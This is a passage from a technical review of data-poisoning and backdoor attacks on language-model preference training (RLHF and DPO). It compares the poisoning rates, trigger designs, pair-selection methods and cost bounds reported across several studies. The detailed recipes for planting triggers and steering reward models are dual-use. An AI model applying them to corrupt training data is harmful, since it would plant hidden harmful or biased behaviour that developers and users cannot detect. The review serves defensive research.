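In most of the added comparisons, an answer with the wanted opinion of the name beat an ordinary answer that annotators had rejected. Others trained the reward model to penalise the opposite opinion, and these were essential for controlling sentiment. Without them, the reward model for one dataset favoured any mention of the name, and over 99% of the time it preferred an answer with the opposite opinion to the original winning answer.

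The researchers added 3,500 comparisons to the Reddit-based Stanford Human Preferences dataset (1% of the total) and 2,000 to Anthropic's HH-RLHF (4.6%). They also added poisoned answers to the supervised fine-tuning examples, at rates of 5.1% and 2.3%. They then had the 11-billion-parameter language model generate 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the answer the reward model scored highest. They repeated this three times.

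An attack counted as successful if the mentions it aimed for became more common and appeared in at least 10% of answers. Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded. Of the 12 that aimed for praise, 11 succeeded, and on HH-RLHF nearly every answer ended up praising the target, whatever the user had asked. Of the 12 that aimed for criticism, 7 succeeded, and the most effective produced it in 75% of answers.

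Criticism of Pfizer was harder to elicit than praise, partly because the language model seldom wrote any, and a reward model can only select from the answers it is given. The attacker added the same number of examples in both attacks. After fine-tuning on poisoned examples from HH-RLHF, the language model praised Pfizer in 11.6% of its answers when the attack aimed for praise, but criticised it in only 0.6% when the attack aimed for criticism. If each answer were an independent draw, a batch of 32 would contain praise 98% of the time and criticism only 18% of the time.

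The reward model also made criticism harder to promote than praise, at least on HH-RLHF. Before poisoning, it scored praise above the original winning answer in 30.5% of comparisons, but criticism in only 13.9%. Poisoning raised these figures to 95.2% and 80.4%. On the Reddit data, the clean reward model favoured criticism slightly more than praise, but attacks promoting criticism still failed more often. Successfully poisoning the reward model was not always enough either. The one trained on the Reddit data to favour criticism of Shell did so 91.6% of the time, but the share of answers criticising Shell fell from 5.3% to 3.0% over the three rounds.

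Poisoning only the fine-tuning examples would probably have achieved much less. When the researchers used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned language model's answers, it rarely selected the ones that mentioned the name until most answers did. They suggest taking the data for the two stages from different sources, so that a single attacker can't easily tamper with both.

### Is test accuracy a good measure of stealth?

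Wu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the reward model loses little accuracy on test comparisons. They argue that even a loss of more than 10% need not make anyone distrust the data, because people often disagree about preferences. This is generous to the attacker, because a reward model that falls from 70% accuracy to 60% has lost half its advantage over random guessing, and a developer with an earlier version for comparison would probably investigate.

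The greater problem is that accuracy can stay the same while behaviour changes a great deal, as experiments by Wang and colleagues show. In each experiment, they flipped 5% of labels, chosen either by RankPoison or at random from comparisons that the shorter answer had won. The figures below are percentages.

| Experiment | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: random flips | Accuracy: RankPoison | Harmful answers: clean | Harmful answers: random flips | Harmful answers: RankPoison |
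|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 9.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 70.2 | 69.7 | 68.9 | 4.7 | 12.1 | 5.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, trained on HH-RLHF | 60.2 | 60.3 | 60.9 | 20.8 | 27.8 | 20.4 |

Random flips left accuracy almost unchanged in every experiment, yet harmful answers rose by a third in one and more than doubled in another. On the two LLaMA models trained on the larger safety dataset, RankPoison lowered accuracy more than random flips did but caused less harm, so ranking the attacks by lost accuracy would put them in the wrong order. Accuracy is probably a poor measure of the harm because it gives every test comparison equal weight, while training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, which may look little like the test set.

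Accuracy was equally poor at revealing the attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues. On ordinary comparisons, their poisoned reward models scored 71.8% on one dataset and 72.7% on the other, while the clean models scored 71.8% and 72.6%. But testers would quickly notice a chatbot that praises an oil company in nearly every answer.

Some influences on preference data introduce no wrong answers, so an accuracy test can't detect them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one language model continue lists of numbers and another judge the results. They instructed the judge to love a particular animal, then marked as better whichever list this instruction had made relatively more likely, though no list was better than another in any ordinary sense. Training on these labels increased the first model's preference for the animal, and training on the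 reversed labels reduced it, but the effect was weak for pandas. However, the judge determined every label and was a copy of the model it influenced, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could do this with a small budget.

An attacker who selects the data may not need to change any labels. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes choosing 25,000 comparisons from a public set of 740,000 so that training on them made models more sycophantic or misaligned. The selection method, which comes from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, favours comparisons in which an instruction to show the trait would strengthen a model's preference for the winning answer. The researchers could also recover a description of the hidden trait from the selected data, so a developer might detect such an attack with a test designed for it.

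Even a developer who finds a strange bias may not suspect an attack. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links several biases in reward models to accidental patterns in their training data. A developer could easily mistake a bias towards long answers planted by RankPoison for one of these. A stricter measure of stealth would therefore depend on whether the developer's usual tests of the finished model would reveal the change, and whether anyone would then trace it to the labels.

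### Why poisoning rates are hard to compare

Promoting one answer took 0.3% of labels, while lengthening all of them took about 3%. These rates measure different things, so they don't show that promoting one answer is ten times as easy.

As with the voting attack that Hillel and colleagues tested, honest comparisons on unrelated subjects would probably do little to stop an attacker from promoting one answer. If the developer added 300,000 of them, the same 90 flips might work as well as before, even though the poisoning rate would fall from 0.3% to less than 0.03%. But almost every comparison contains some evidence about length, so additional honest data would counteract an attack on length. The number of flips is therefore more useful for measuring attacks with a narrow goal, such as promoting one answer, and the poisoning rate is more useful for those with a broad goal, such as changing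 the preferred length.

The studies also measure success differently. Wu and colleagues' complete success at 0.3% meant that the reward model ranked the target above the other answers. Wang and colleagues measured what the finished model wrote, and ranking an answer higher doesn't guarantee that a model will write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that models trained with DPO on data with 10% of comparisons poisoned learned the attacker's preference but expressed it only partly in their own answers. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) measured the difference in treatment between groups, and reported a 23% gap after poisoning 1% of the data made a medical chatbot refuse questions from one racial group.

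A single poisoning rate can also suggest a threshold where there is none. PoisonBench, a set of poisoning tests, distinguishes attacks that insert particular content from attacks that worsen one aspect of a model's behaviour, such as its helpfulness, when a trigger is present. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that these tests found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the change in behaviour. If so, the rate an attack needs depends on how large a change the researchers count as success. Even with the same goal and measure of success, a rate may not carry over to another dataset, because success depends on how the feature differences are arranged, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* found for label flips against DPO.

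## Hidden triggers, and whether a poisoned reward model yields a poisoned language model

To avoid detection in testing, an attacker can plant a backdoor that stays hidden until a prompt contains the trigger. For the attack to work under RLHF, the reward model must learn to favour bad answers to triggered prompts, and the policy must then learn to write them. In experiments, the first step has been much easier than the second.

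### What a backdoor has to change

Let y be a safe answer to the prompt x, let z be a harmful one, and let x + t be the same prompt with the trigger added. Rando and Tramèr define the attacker's goal for the reward model as

r(x, y) > r(x, z) and r(x + t, z) > r(x + t, y).

The reward model has to learn to score the safe answer lower when the trigger is present, while still scoring it higher when the trigger is absent.

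The attacker also has a goal for the finished policy, which Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, write as a constrained maximisation. With at most K poisoned pairs, the attacker maximises

Pr[harmful answer | triggered prompt]

while keeping Pr[harmful answer | ordinary prompt] below a small limit γ.

In theory the second goal follows from the first if the reversal is large enough. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the harmful answer by exp(g/β), where g is that answer's lead in score. Suppose the reference policy gives the harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and β is 0.3. A lead of 1 raises its probability to 2.7%, a lead of 2 to 44%, and a lead of 3 to 96%. So a reversal with a small lead may change very little, and the rarer the harmful answer was to begin with, the larger the lead needed to make it likely.

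### From 0.5% to 5%

Rando and Tramèr tested both steps on Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using about 42,500 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. They added a trigger word to a random share of the prompts and flipped the labels of those pairs. They measured how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher on about 2,200 test pairs.

| Poisoning rate | Accuracy without the trigger (%) | Accuracy with the trigger (%) |
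|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 |

Poisoning 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the total, cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73.3% to 42.5% without reducing it on ordinary ones, so a developer who tested the model on ordinary pairs would have seen nothing wrong. The attack worked about as well with six other triggers, one of them a single character, and a reward model with 13 billion parameters was no more resistant.

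Still, 42.5% is some way from the reversal that the definition requires. If the trigger reversed the ranking of every pair, a reward model that ranks 74.5% of ordinary pairs correctly would rank only 25.5% of triggered pairs correctly. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attack achieved about two-thirds of that drop, and the reward model favoured the harmful answer in only slightly more than half of the triggered pairs. At 5%, the reversal was nearly complete. The harmful answers' lead in score also grew with the poisoning rate.

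The policy was harder to change. Rando and Tramèr trained policies of 7 and 13 billion parameters with PPO against the poisoned 7-billion-parameter reward models, then used a clean reward model to score the policies' answers to 224 test prompts. They removed the trigger before scoring so only the answer could affect the score. The backdoor appeared in both sizes of policy at a poisoning rate of 5%, but not at 4%, and it grew stronger at 10%. Once it appeared, it worked on requests and subjects that were not in the policy's training, while answers to ordinary prompts stayed as safe as before.

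Five per cent of this dataset is about 2,100 pairs, which Rando and Tramèr think might be impractical for a real attacker to poison. That would be a lot for an outsider, but two of InstructGPT's contractors would together have supplied about five per cent of its preference data.

Either of two changes to the experiment lowered the required share of poisoned data to 3%. The first was running PPO over the prompts twice. This produced a weaker backdoor than a single pass at 5%, even though the policy was trained on triggered prompts more often in total, so the share of poisoned data seems to matter more than the number of exposures. The second was poisoning only conversations about murder. That attack worked well on murder but spread little to other harmful subjects. Training the model to be helpful as well as harmless made no difference.

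All of these results depend on the developer reusing the reward model's training prompts during PPO. If the trigger never appears in those prompts, the policy earns no reward for responding to it. Raising the poisoning rate therefore helps the attacker in two ways, by strengthening the reversal in the reward model and by putting more triggered prompts into PPO. The experiment always raised both together, so it can't show how much each contributed, or whether any backdoor would survive if the developer collected fresh prompts for PPO.

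Another obstacle, which accuracy figures don't capture, is that PPO can reinforce only answers that the policy writes. If a policy gives a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in 1,000, a single pass over 212 such prompts will probably produce none, and a pass over 2,100 will produce about two. PPO then has almost no harmful answers to reinforce, however strongly the reward model favours them.

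### Poisoning the example answers as well

An attacker can avoid this obstacle by teaching the model to give harmful answers before PPO begins. Sanderson and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and on three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They first fine-tuned each model on 24,500 example answers, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. In the poisoned runs, they added a trigger phrase to some of those requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for the fine-tuned models to comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger.

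Clean preference training, with either PPO or DPO, then brought compliance back down to nearly zero. When the fine-tuning data was clean and only the reward model was poisoned, through 5% of the preference pairs, the policy trained with PPO also almost never complied.

When the researchers poisoned both stages, the backdoor survived PPO in the larger models. On Llama 3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) and 5% of the preference pairs made answers to triggered prompts clearly more harmful. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, resisted the combined attack even when 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as a capacity threshold, below which a model can't retain the backdoor through PPO, but one small model is weak evidence for a threshold.

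They also argue that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor from fine-tuning without removing it, but one of their own experiments suggests otherwise. When they ran a clean round of DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO, the backdoor largely disappeared, and PPO with a poisoned reward model failed to bring it back. However, a backdoor planted during the DPO round survived into PPO. It seems that a poisoned reward model can preserve harmful behaviour that the policy still shows when PPO starts, but has trouble reviving behaviour that has already gone.

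A developer who tested only the reward model's data or only the fine-tuning data, keeping the rest of the pipeline clean, would conclude in either case that the poison was harmless. Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion.

### Do the two experiments conflict?

Rando and Tramèr poisoned 5% of the preference data and produced a backdoor that survived PPO, while Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the same share with almost no effect. Differences in fine-tuning explain most of the disagreement. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned their starting models on the preferred answers from the poisoned dataset, so the models had already seen triggered prompts paired with the more harmful answer. Their successful runs therefore resemble the combined attack in Sanderson and colleagues' later paper, which also succeeded. Poisoned fine-tuning alone was not enough in Rando and Tramèr's experiments,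 since models trained on the same data without PPO did not extend the harmful behaviour to new prompts and subjects.

The remaining conflict depends on a footnote in which Rando and Tramèr write that they included poisoned data in fine-tuning for simplicity, and that the attack works even if the fine-tuning data is benign. They give no figures for this, so it is unclear what poisoning rate the attack then needs or how strong the backdoor is.

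Both papers could be right, because their starting models differed. Sanderson and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of explicit refusals, and without a trigger those models hardly ever complied with a harmful request. Rando and Tramèr used the preferred answers in Anthropic's dataset, and their fine-tuned models wrote noticeably more harmful answers before clean PPO than after it. Such a model may give harmful answers often enough for a poisoned reward model to reinforce them, even if nobody has tampered with its fine-tuning. Sanderson and colleagues also ran PPO with a fairly strong pull towards the reference policy (β = 0.3) and trained only a small set of added weights, either of which might have made the policy harder to change.

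This explanation is plausible but untested. Repeating the 2023 experiment with clean fine-tuning data, and reporting the result at each poisoning rate, would test it. We cannot yet infer that a policy is compromised because its reward model is, and the failed attempt by Baumgärtner and colleagues to make a model criticise Shell is another reason to doubt that inference. The 5% threshold probably applies to one experimental set-up rather than to RLHF in general.

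### When the labels train the policy directly

DPO is easier to poison than PPO because the policy doesn't have to generate the harmful answer before training can reinforce it. The answer is already in the dataset, and training raises its probability relative to the safe one. Qwen3 1.7B, which was hard to poison through PPO, was easy to poison through DPO. With clean fine-tuning data, Sanderson and colleagues needed to poison only 2% of the preference pairs for the model to comply with every triggered request in their test, and 1.5% gave 92.8% compliance.

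Poisoning the fine-tuning data as well reduced the requirement further. With 0.5% of the refusals poisoned, poisoning 1% of the preference pairs was enough to reach 100%. The researchers describe this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between the two stages, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. If they used all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the split attack took about 450 poisoned examples and the attack on DPO alone about 640, so splitting took fewer examples than their comparison suggests.

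Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for DPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, where the attack succeeds with 0.5% of the data poisoned. The attacker first trains a model with DPO on the clean dataset, then computes how far the chosen answer's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's in each pair. The attacker adds the trigger to the pairs with the largest gaps and flips their labels, because these flips should affect the model most.

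The researchers used GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. The table gives average ratings for Llama 2 7B after two and five passes over the data.

| Poisoning rate | Random pairs, 2 passes | Selected pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Selected pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
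| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Selecting which pairs to poison clearly helps, but poisoning a selected 0.5% made almost no difference after two passes and matched the effect of poisoning a random 4% only after five. The attacker also has to know the whole dataset and the model. The most influential 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, while those for Llama 2 7B had almost nothing in common with either. Someone who poisons a public dataset without knowing who will train on it could easily select the wrong pairs.

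With random pairs, DPO needed about 4–5% poisoning, much the same as PPO in the 2023 experiment. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO only when the attacker selects which pairs to poison. They also compared the two methods directly, with 10% of pairs poisoned at random, and found similar results. At such a high rate, though, both attacks may have been near their maximum effect, so the result doesn't rule out the large difference that Sanderson and colleagues found at lower rates. Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection against PPO. At 3%, it lowered the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts to 29.0%, compared with 38.2% for random pairs, but according to Pathmanathan and colleagues, here too the stronger effect on the reward model did not make the attack on the policy more efficient.

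Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that models were easier to poison when β was lower, and that attacks without a trigger required flipping far more labels. To make a model harmful in general, the attacker had to flip around 25% of labels, even when selecting which ones to flip. A trigger makes poisoning easier because no honest pair contains it, so no honest label contradicts the attacker's. Without one, the attacker has to outweigh the honest labels on similar requests.

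### Why some models resist and others do not

The broadest comparison of models is *PoisonBench*, by Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024). They used DPO on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and left the fine-tuning data clean. In one group of attacks, they added a trigger to the prompt in 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset and rewrote the preferred answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration.

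They measured success as the increase in how often the model mentioned the target:

attack success = f(triggered prompts) − f(clean model),

where f is the share of answers containing the mention and the clean model is one trained in the same way on unpoisoned data. Stealth was 1 minus the difference between the poisoned model's rate on ordinary prompts and the clean model's. Nearly all the models were stealthy by this measure, with the rate on ordinary prompts typically within 2 percentage points of the clean model's.

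Averaged over the four targets, success ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen1.5-14B. Model size did not explain the difference. In the Qwen2.5 family, average success rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion.

The attack's success depends heavily on the target and the trigger, so a low score doesn't show that a model is robust. On Llama 3 8B, the attack raised mentions of Trump by 86 points and of Tesla by only 6. When Fu and colleagues kept Tesla as the target and changed the trigger, success on the same model rose as high as 97 points. Triggers that didn't fit naturally with the surrounding text tended to work best. An attacker who can try several triggers on a copy of the model would presumably find one that works well.

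They also attacked particular qualities of the answers by flipping labels in 5% of another dataset, UltraFeedback. When the trigger was present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty scores never fell by more than 12. A variant of DPO designed to cope with noisy labels gave little protection in their test on Llama 2 7B, which is unsurprising because an attacker's label errors are not random. The attack's average success was 28.6 points, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO.

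To see how the effect depends on the poisoning rate, Fu and colleagues varied the rate from 0.01% to 5%. For mentions of Tesla by Qwen1.5-14B, they fitted the equation

log f = 154ρ − 7.36,

where ρ is the poisoning rate as a fraction. They take such log-linear relationships as a sign that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. The equation suggests the reverse. Going from no poison to 0.1% raises the share of answers that mention Tesla from about 0.06% to 0.07%, which nobody would notice. Each additional percentage point of poison then multiplies the share by 4.7.

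The fit is also rough. At 5% the equation predicts that 140% of answers would mention Tesla, so the curve must flatten before that point. At 3% it predicts 6.5%, whereas the main experiment found an increase of about 65 points. It is safer to conclude only that the effect grows more than proportionally with the amount of poison, at least until it nears its ceiling, than to forecast with the equation.

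### Preferring an answer without giving it

Even under DPO, a model can learn the attacker's preference without showing it in its output. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes an experiment in which the attacker wanted the model to express a negative view of AI in response to any prompt about it. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs and trained two models with DPO.

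| Model | Poisoned training pairs on which the model favours the attacker's answer: before | After | Attack success on new prompts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

The attack was almost perfect when measured by the models' preferences, and it scored slightly higher on the model that then misbehaved less. The researchers suggest that this is because DPO trains on the relative probability of two answers. Suppose the log-probabilities of the attacker's answer and the rejected one start at −100 and −95. If training moves them to −101 and −110, the model now strongly favours the attacker's answer over the rejected one, even though both have become less likely. The probability they lost may have gone to a third answer that appears in neither column of the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability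 of the attacker's answer directly, and the same paper reports success rates of 82% to 100% for attacks on it.

More simply, part of the gap may arise because the models memorised the poisoned pairs without generalising from them. The first two columns cover pairs the models had trained on, while the next two cover prompts they had never seen. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. The experiment is good evidence that a model's preferences on poisoned data overstate the poisoning's effect on its behaviour, but weaker evidence of the cause.

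In RLHF, the explicit reward model can favour harmful answers that the policy never writes, and so can DPO's implicit reward model. With DPO, the attacker does not need the policy to produce a harmful answer during training, but this does not guarantee that the policy will produce one afterwards.

### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

The trigger in that experiment was a subject, AI, and users would set it off without knowing it existed. Fu and colleagues found that triggers could also work in forms that were not in the training data. They labelled prompts with a year and poisoned only those with the two latest years. Llama 3 8B's answers then scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts with an earlier year and about 27 on prompts with a poisoned year. On prompts with two still later years, which were not in the training data, the scores were 28 and 32. Paraphrases of a fixed trigger phrase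 also had some effect, but much less than the original wording.

Dutta and colleagues designed an attack triggered by an emotion. It aims to make the model give harmful answers when a violent request comes with an expression of anger, however the anger is worded. They generated thousands of angry sentences with GPT-4.1, grouped them by their features inside a language model, and used a representative sentence from each group in the poisoned pairs. When they poisoned 1% of the data, Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests accompanied by angry sentences it had not seen in training.

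That figure needs a baseline, because these models often complied anyway. A version of the same model poisoned with a fixed, rare word answered 48% of the same kind of requests harmfully, even though the word was absent. The attack itself therefore added closer to 24 percentage points than to 72. The researchers also report how often the models answered harmfully outside the target group, about 24% of the time for this model, but only a quarter of those prompts are violent requests, so this rate makes the models look safer than they were.

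The attack also carried over to PPO at the same 1% poisoning rate. Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful answers to 66% of angry violent requests after the emotional attack, compared with 44% after the fixed-word attack, and Gemma 2B gave them to 57%, compared with 42%. The poisoning rate is well below the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed, but Dutta and colleagues followed the same general pipeline, with poisoned data in fine-tuning, and confined the attack to violent requests. Their models were also far from reliably safe even without the trigger, so PPO had many harmful answers to reinforce.

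## What an attack costs, and how many added comparisons are enough

Experiments reveal that particular attacks worked at particular poisoning rates. They can't reveal whether a cheaper attack would also have worked, since nobody can try every way of corrupting a dataset. A theorem can cover every attack at once, at least in a simplified model of training. The quantity at issue is the minimum attack cost: the smallest change to the data after which training yields a policy within a stated distance of the target. For an attacker who adds comparisons to a clean dataset D, it is

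min |A| such that ‖π(D ∪ A) − π†‖₁ ≤ ε.

Here A is the set of added comparisons, π(D ∪ A) is the policy that training produces from the combined data, π† is the target policy and ε is the tolerance. The distance is the one in Nika and colleagues' definition of poisoning. A larger ε may lower the minimum but cannot raise it, because more policies are then close enough to the target.

### Counts, rates and money

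The cost of an attack is the number of comparisons the attacker adds. Dividing this number by the size of the dataset gives a poisoning rate, but some researchers use the final dataset and others use only the clean data. If an attacker adds 1,000 comparisons to 9,000 clean ones, the poisoning rate is 10% of the final data or about 11% of the clean data. When the added comparisons outnumber the clean ones, the rate relative to the clean data exceeds 100%.

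To get a cost in money, we'd also need the price of each change and the cost of gaining access. The operator of a malicious training platform pays almost nothing for one more flip once the platform is running, whereas someone who bribes annotators may pay for each one. Making 10,000 changes could therefore be trivial for one attacker and unaffordable for another. Nika and colleagues count comparisons but don't price them. They also count every added comparison equally, although writing an answer with exactly the right features may take far more work than copying it.

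### Who can rely on which bound

Researchers can seldom calculate the minimum exactly, so they try to find upper and lower bounds on it. An upper bound usually comes from constructing an attack and counting its changes. An attacker then knows how many changes are enough, and a developer knows that an attack of that size exists. The developer still can't rule out a much smaller attack, since the true minimum could be four comparisons even when the upper bound is 70,000.

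Only a lower bound can reassure a developer, because it rules out every attack below a certain size, including those nobody has thought of. This is also why it is usually harder to prove. A lower bound can be correct but too low to be useful, such as "at least one comparison".

If the two bounds meet, they fix the minimum. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, achieved this for several simple learners. They imagined a teacher who knows the learner's algorithm and wants the smallest training set from which it will learn a chosen model. An attacker with an empty dataset to fill has the same problem. For logistic regression with a penalty of strength λ on large weights, teaching an exact list of weights ω† takes

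⌈λ‖ω†‖² / ξmax⌉

examples, where ‖ω†‖ is the length of the weight vector, the brackets mean rounding up, and ξmax is a constant of about 0.278. If the teacher cares only about which of two classes the learner picks, one example is enough. Any positive multiple of ω† gives the same classes, so the teacher can aim for a tiny one.

These results also apply to preference data, because fitting a linear Bradley-Terry reward model is logistic regression on feature differences, but they do not account for the clean data.

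### How an added comparison moves the reward model

Nika and colleagues add the clean data back to the analysis. Their reward model is linear, r(x, y) = ω · φ(x, y), where ω is a set of weights and φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features whose length as a vector is at most 1. Their policies are log-linear, so the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), where θ is another set of weights and ψ another fixed list of features. They assume that the developer finds the exact minimum of the reward model's loss plus the penalty (λ/2)‖ω‖², and then the exact best policy for that reward.

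The attacker knows the clean dataset, the reference policy and the training method. The attacker can also find two answers whose feature difference equals any chosen vector. This is a generous assumption for text, because a language model computes its features from whole sentences and there may be no sensible sentence with the features the attacker wants. An attacker who can only flip labels must use the feature differences already in the dataset.

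Each possible reward model is a point in d-dimensional space, with its weights as coordinates. The points that lead to a policy close enough to the target form a target region. This region has flat sides if there is no penalty for leaving the reference policy, and curved sides if there is. Each flat side marks where the target's chosen answer starts to outscore some alternative. Training on clean data puts the reward model at one point, and each added comparison pulls that point towards the region. If the clean data already puts it inside, the attack needs no added comparisons.

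In penalised RLHF, the attacker can aim for the reward β log(π†/π_ref), which makes the target policy π† exactly optimal. (This is the identity behind DPO, used in the other direction.) The weight vector ω† of that reward gets longer as the target moves away from the reference policy and as β rises. A smaller β, which penalises departures from the reference policy less, therefore reduces the number of comparisons the attacker needs to add.

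There is a limit to how much one comparison can contribute. Suppose that, under the target reward, the winning answer of an added pair leads by t points. The pair's pull in the direction of ω†, multiplied by the length of ω†, is

t / (1 + e^t).

A larger feature difference gives the pair more influence on the reward model, but it also raises the probability the model assigns to the label, and a label that already has a high probability barely changes the model. These two effects balance at a lead of about 1.28 points, where the expression reaches its maximum, ξmax.

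### Four comparisons, or 71,800

For penalised RLHF, Nika and colleagues prove that the minimum cost is at most

⌈(λ‖ω†‖² + 2N‖ω†‖/(1 − γ)²) / ξmax⌉.

N is the number of clean comparisons. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps in multi-step tasks, and it is 0 when the task is a single answer to one prompt. The λ term is the resistance from the penalty on large weights, and the N term allows for resistance from the clean data.

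With λ = 1, ‖ω†‖ = 1, γ = 0 and no clean data, the formula gives 1/0.278 = 3.59, which rounds up to four comparisons. At the target, the weight penalty pulls back with a strength of 1. Three comparisons can supply at most 0.84 in total, which is too little to hold the reward model there. Four are enough, because each can supply 0.25 if its winning answer leads by about 0.81 points.

With 10,000 clean comparisons, the bound rises to about 71,800, or about seven added comparisons for every clean one. The attacker would then have supplied 88% of the final dataset. Such an attack would not be subtle, but the figure rests on an assumption about the clean data that is very pessimistic for the attacker. Two feature vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, and the term 2N covers the case in which every clean comparison has this maximum difference and pulls directly away from the target.

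The proof contains a more informative count. If g is the slope of the clean data's loss at the target, including the weight penalty, then the number of additions that produces exactly ω† is

⌈|ω† · g| / ξmax⌉.

This depends on what the clean labels say about the target. Suppose that the target concerns a single feature, such as flattery, and gives it a weight of 1. Suppose also that the two answers in each clean pair differ by 1 in that feature, unless the table says otherwise. The target reward then predicts that people will choose the more flattering answer 73% of the time. With λ = 1, the count gives these approximate costs:

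| Clean comparisons | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers never differ in flattery | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 73% favour flattery, as the target predicts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% favour flattery | 830 | 8,300 | 83,000 |
| 27% favour flattery | 1,660 | 16,600 | 166,000 |
| General upper bound | 7,190 | 71,800 | 718,000 |

Even when honest annotators dislike flattery as strongly as the target reward favours it, the attack needs less than a quarter of the comparisons in the general bound. When the clean data contains no evidence about flattery, the amount of clean data doesn't affect how many comparisons the attack needs. The same is nearly true of a rare trigger.

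The more informative count needs care when there are many features. Nika and colleagues state the result with the added feature differences pointing along ω†, but additions can cancel the clean data's pull only if they line up with g, as they do in the proof. If g is nearly perpendicular to ω†, the formula gives a small number of additions, but their feature differences may have to be longer than 2, the maximum the setting allows. The worked figure of 71,800 is unaffected, because with ‖ω†‖ = 1 a permitted feature difference can always supply a pull of at least 0.278 in the direction of g.

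The attack also uses identical comparisons, so a developer could defeat it as described by removing exact duplicates, though different texts could in principle have the same feature difference.

Nika and colleagues give another bound for an attacker who only has to get near the target. It replaces ‖ω†‖ with quantities such as the divergence between the target and reference policies and the variety of the clean data. The bound is proportional to N in the theorem but to N² at the end of the appendix proof. This discrepancy has little effect on the overall result, because the simpler bound already covers an attack that reaches the target exactly, and such an attack also gets near it.

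### A lower bound that large datasets erase

For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Let θ† be the weights of the target policy and θ_ref those of the reference policy. The attacker must add at least

2⌈(λ / 2ξmax) · (‖θ† − θ_ref‖ − √ε′)²⌉ − N

comparisons, where ε′ is a tolerance on the weights large enough to include every policy within ε of the target. With no clean data, the paper's upper bound has the same form, though it requires a smaller ε′, so the two nearly meet.

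Nika and colleagues get the −N term by starting with the number of comparisons an attacker would need if the dataset were empty. They then subtract N, which assumes the best case for the attacker, where all N clean comparisons are ones the attacker would have added anyway. The resulting lower bound is valid, but every clean comparison weakens it, even one that strongly contradicts the target.

With λ = 1 and N = 10,000, the bound stays below zero unless the target's weights are at least about 53 units from the reference policy's, even with the tolerance set to zero. A distance of 10 can multiply the odds between two answers by as much as e^20, or nearly 500 million. These figures suggest that requiring a distant target is restrictive, at least for answers whose features differ substantially, though Nika and colleagues call it "not restrictive" in practice. They do acknowledge that the bound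 is uninformative for nearby targets or large datasets. A developer with 10,000 honest comparisons would usually learn nothing from it about how safe they are.

### Is DPO harder to poison in theory?

Dividing the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF gives a number κ, and it follows that

cost for DPO ≥ κ · cost for RLHF.

If κ is above 1, the attacker must add more comparisons to poison DPO than RLHF. If κ is below 1, we can't determine from the theorem which attack requires fewer. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy.

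For a target at a distance of 10, with β = 0.1, λ = 1 and the same features in the reward model and the policy, the matching reward weights have length 1, as in the earlier example. With no clean data, an attack needs four added comparisons against RLHF and 360 against DPO, so DPO appears much harder to attack.

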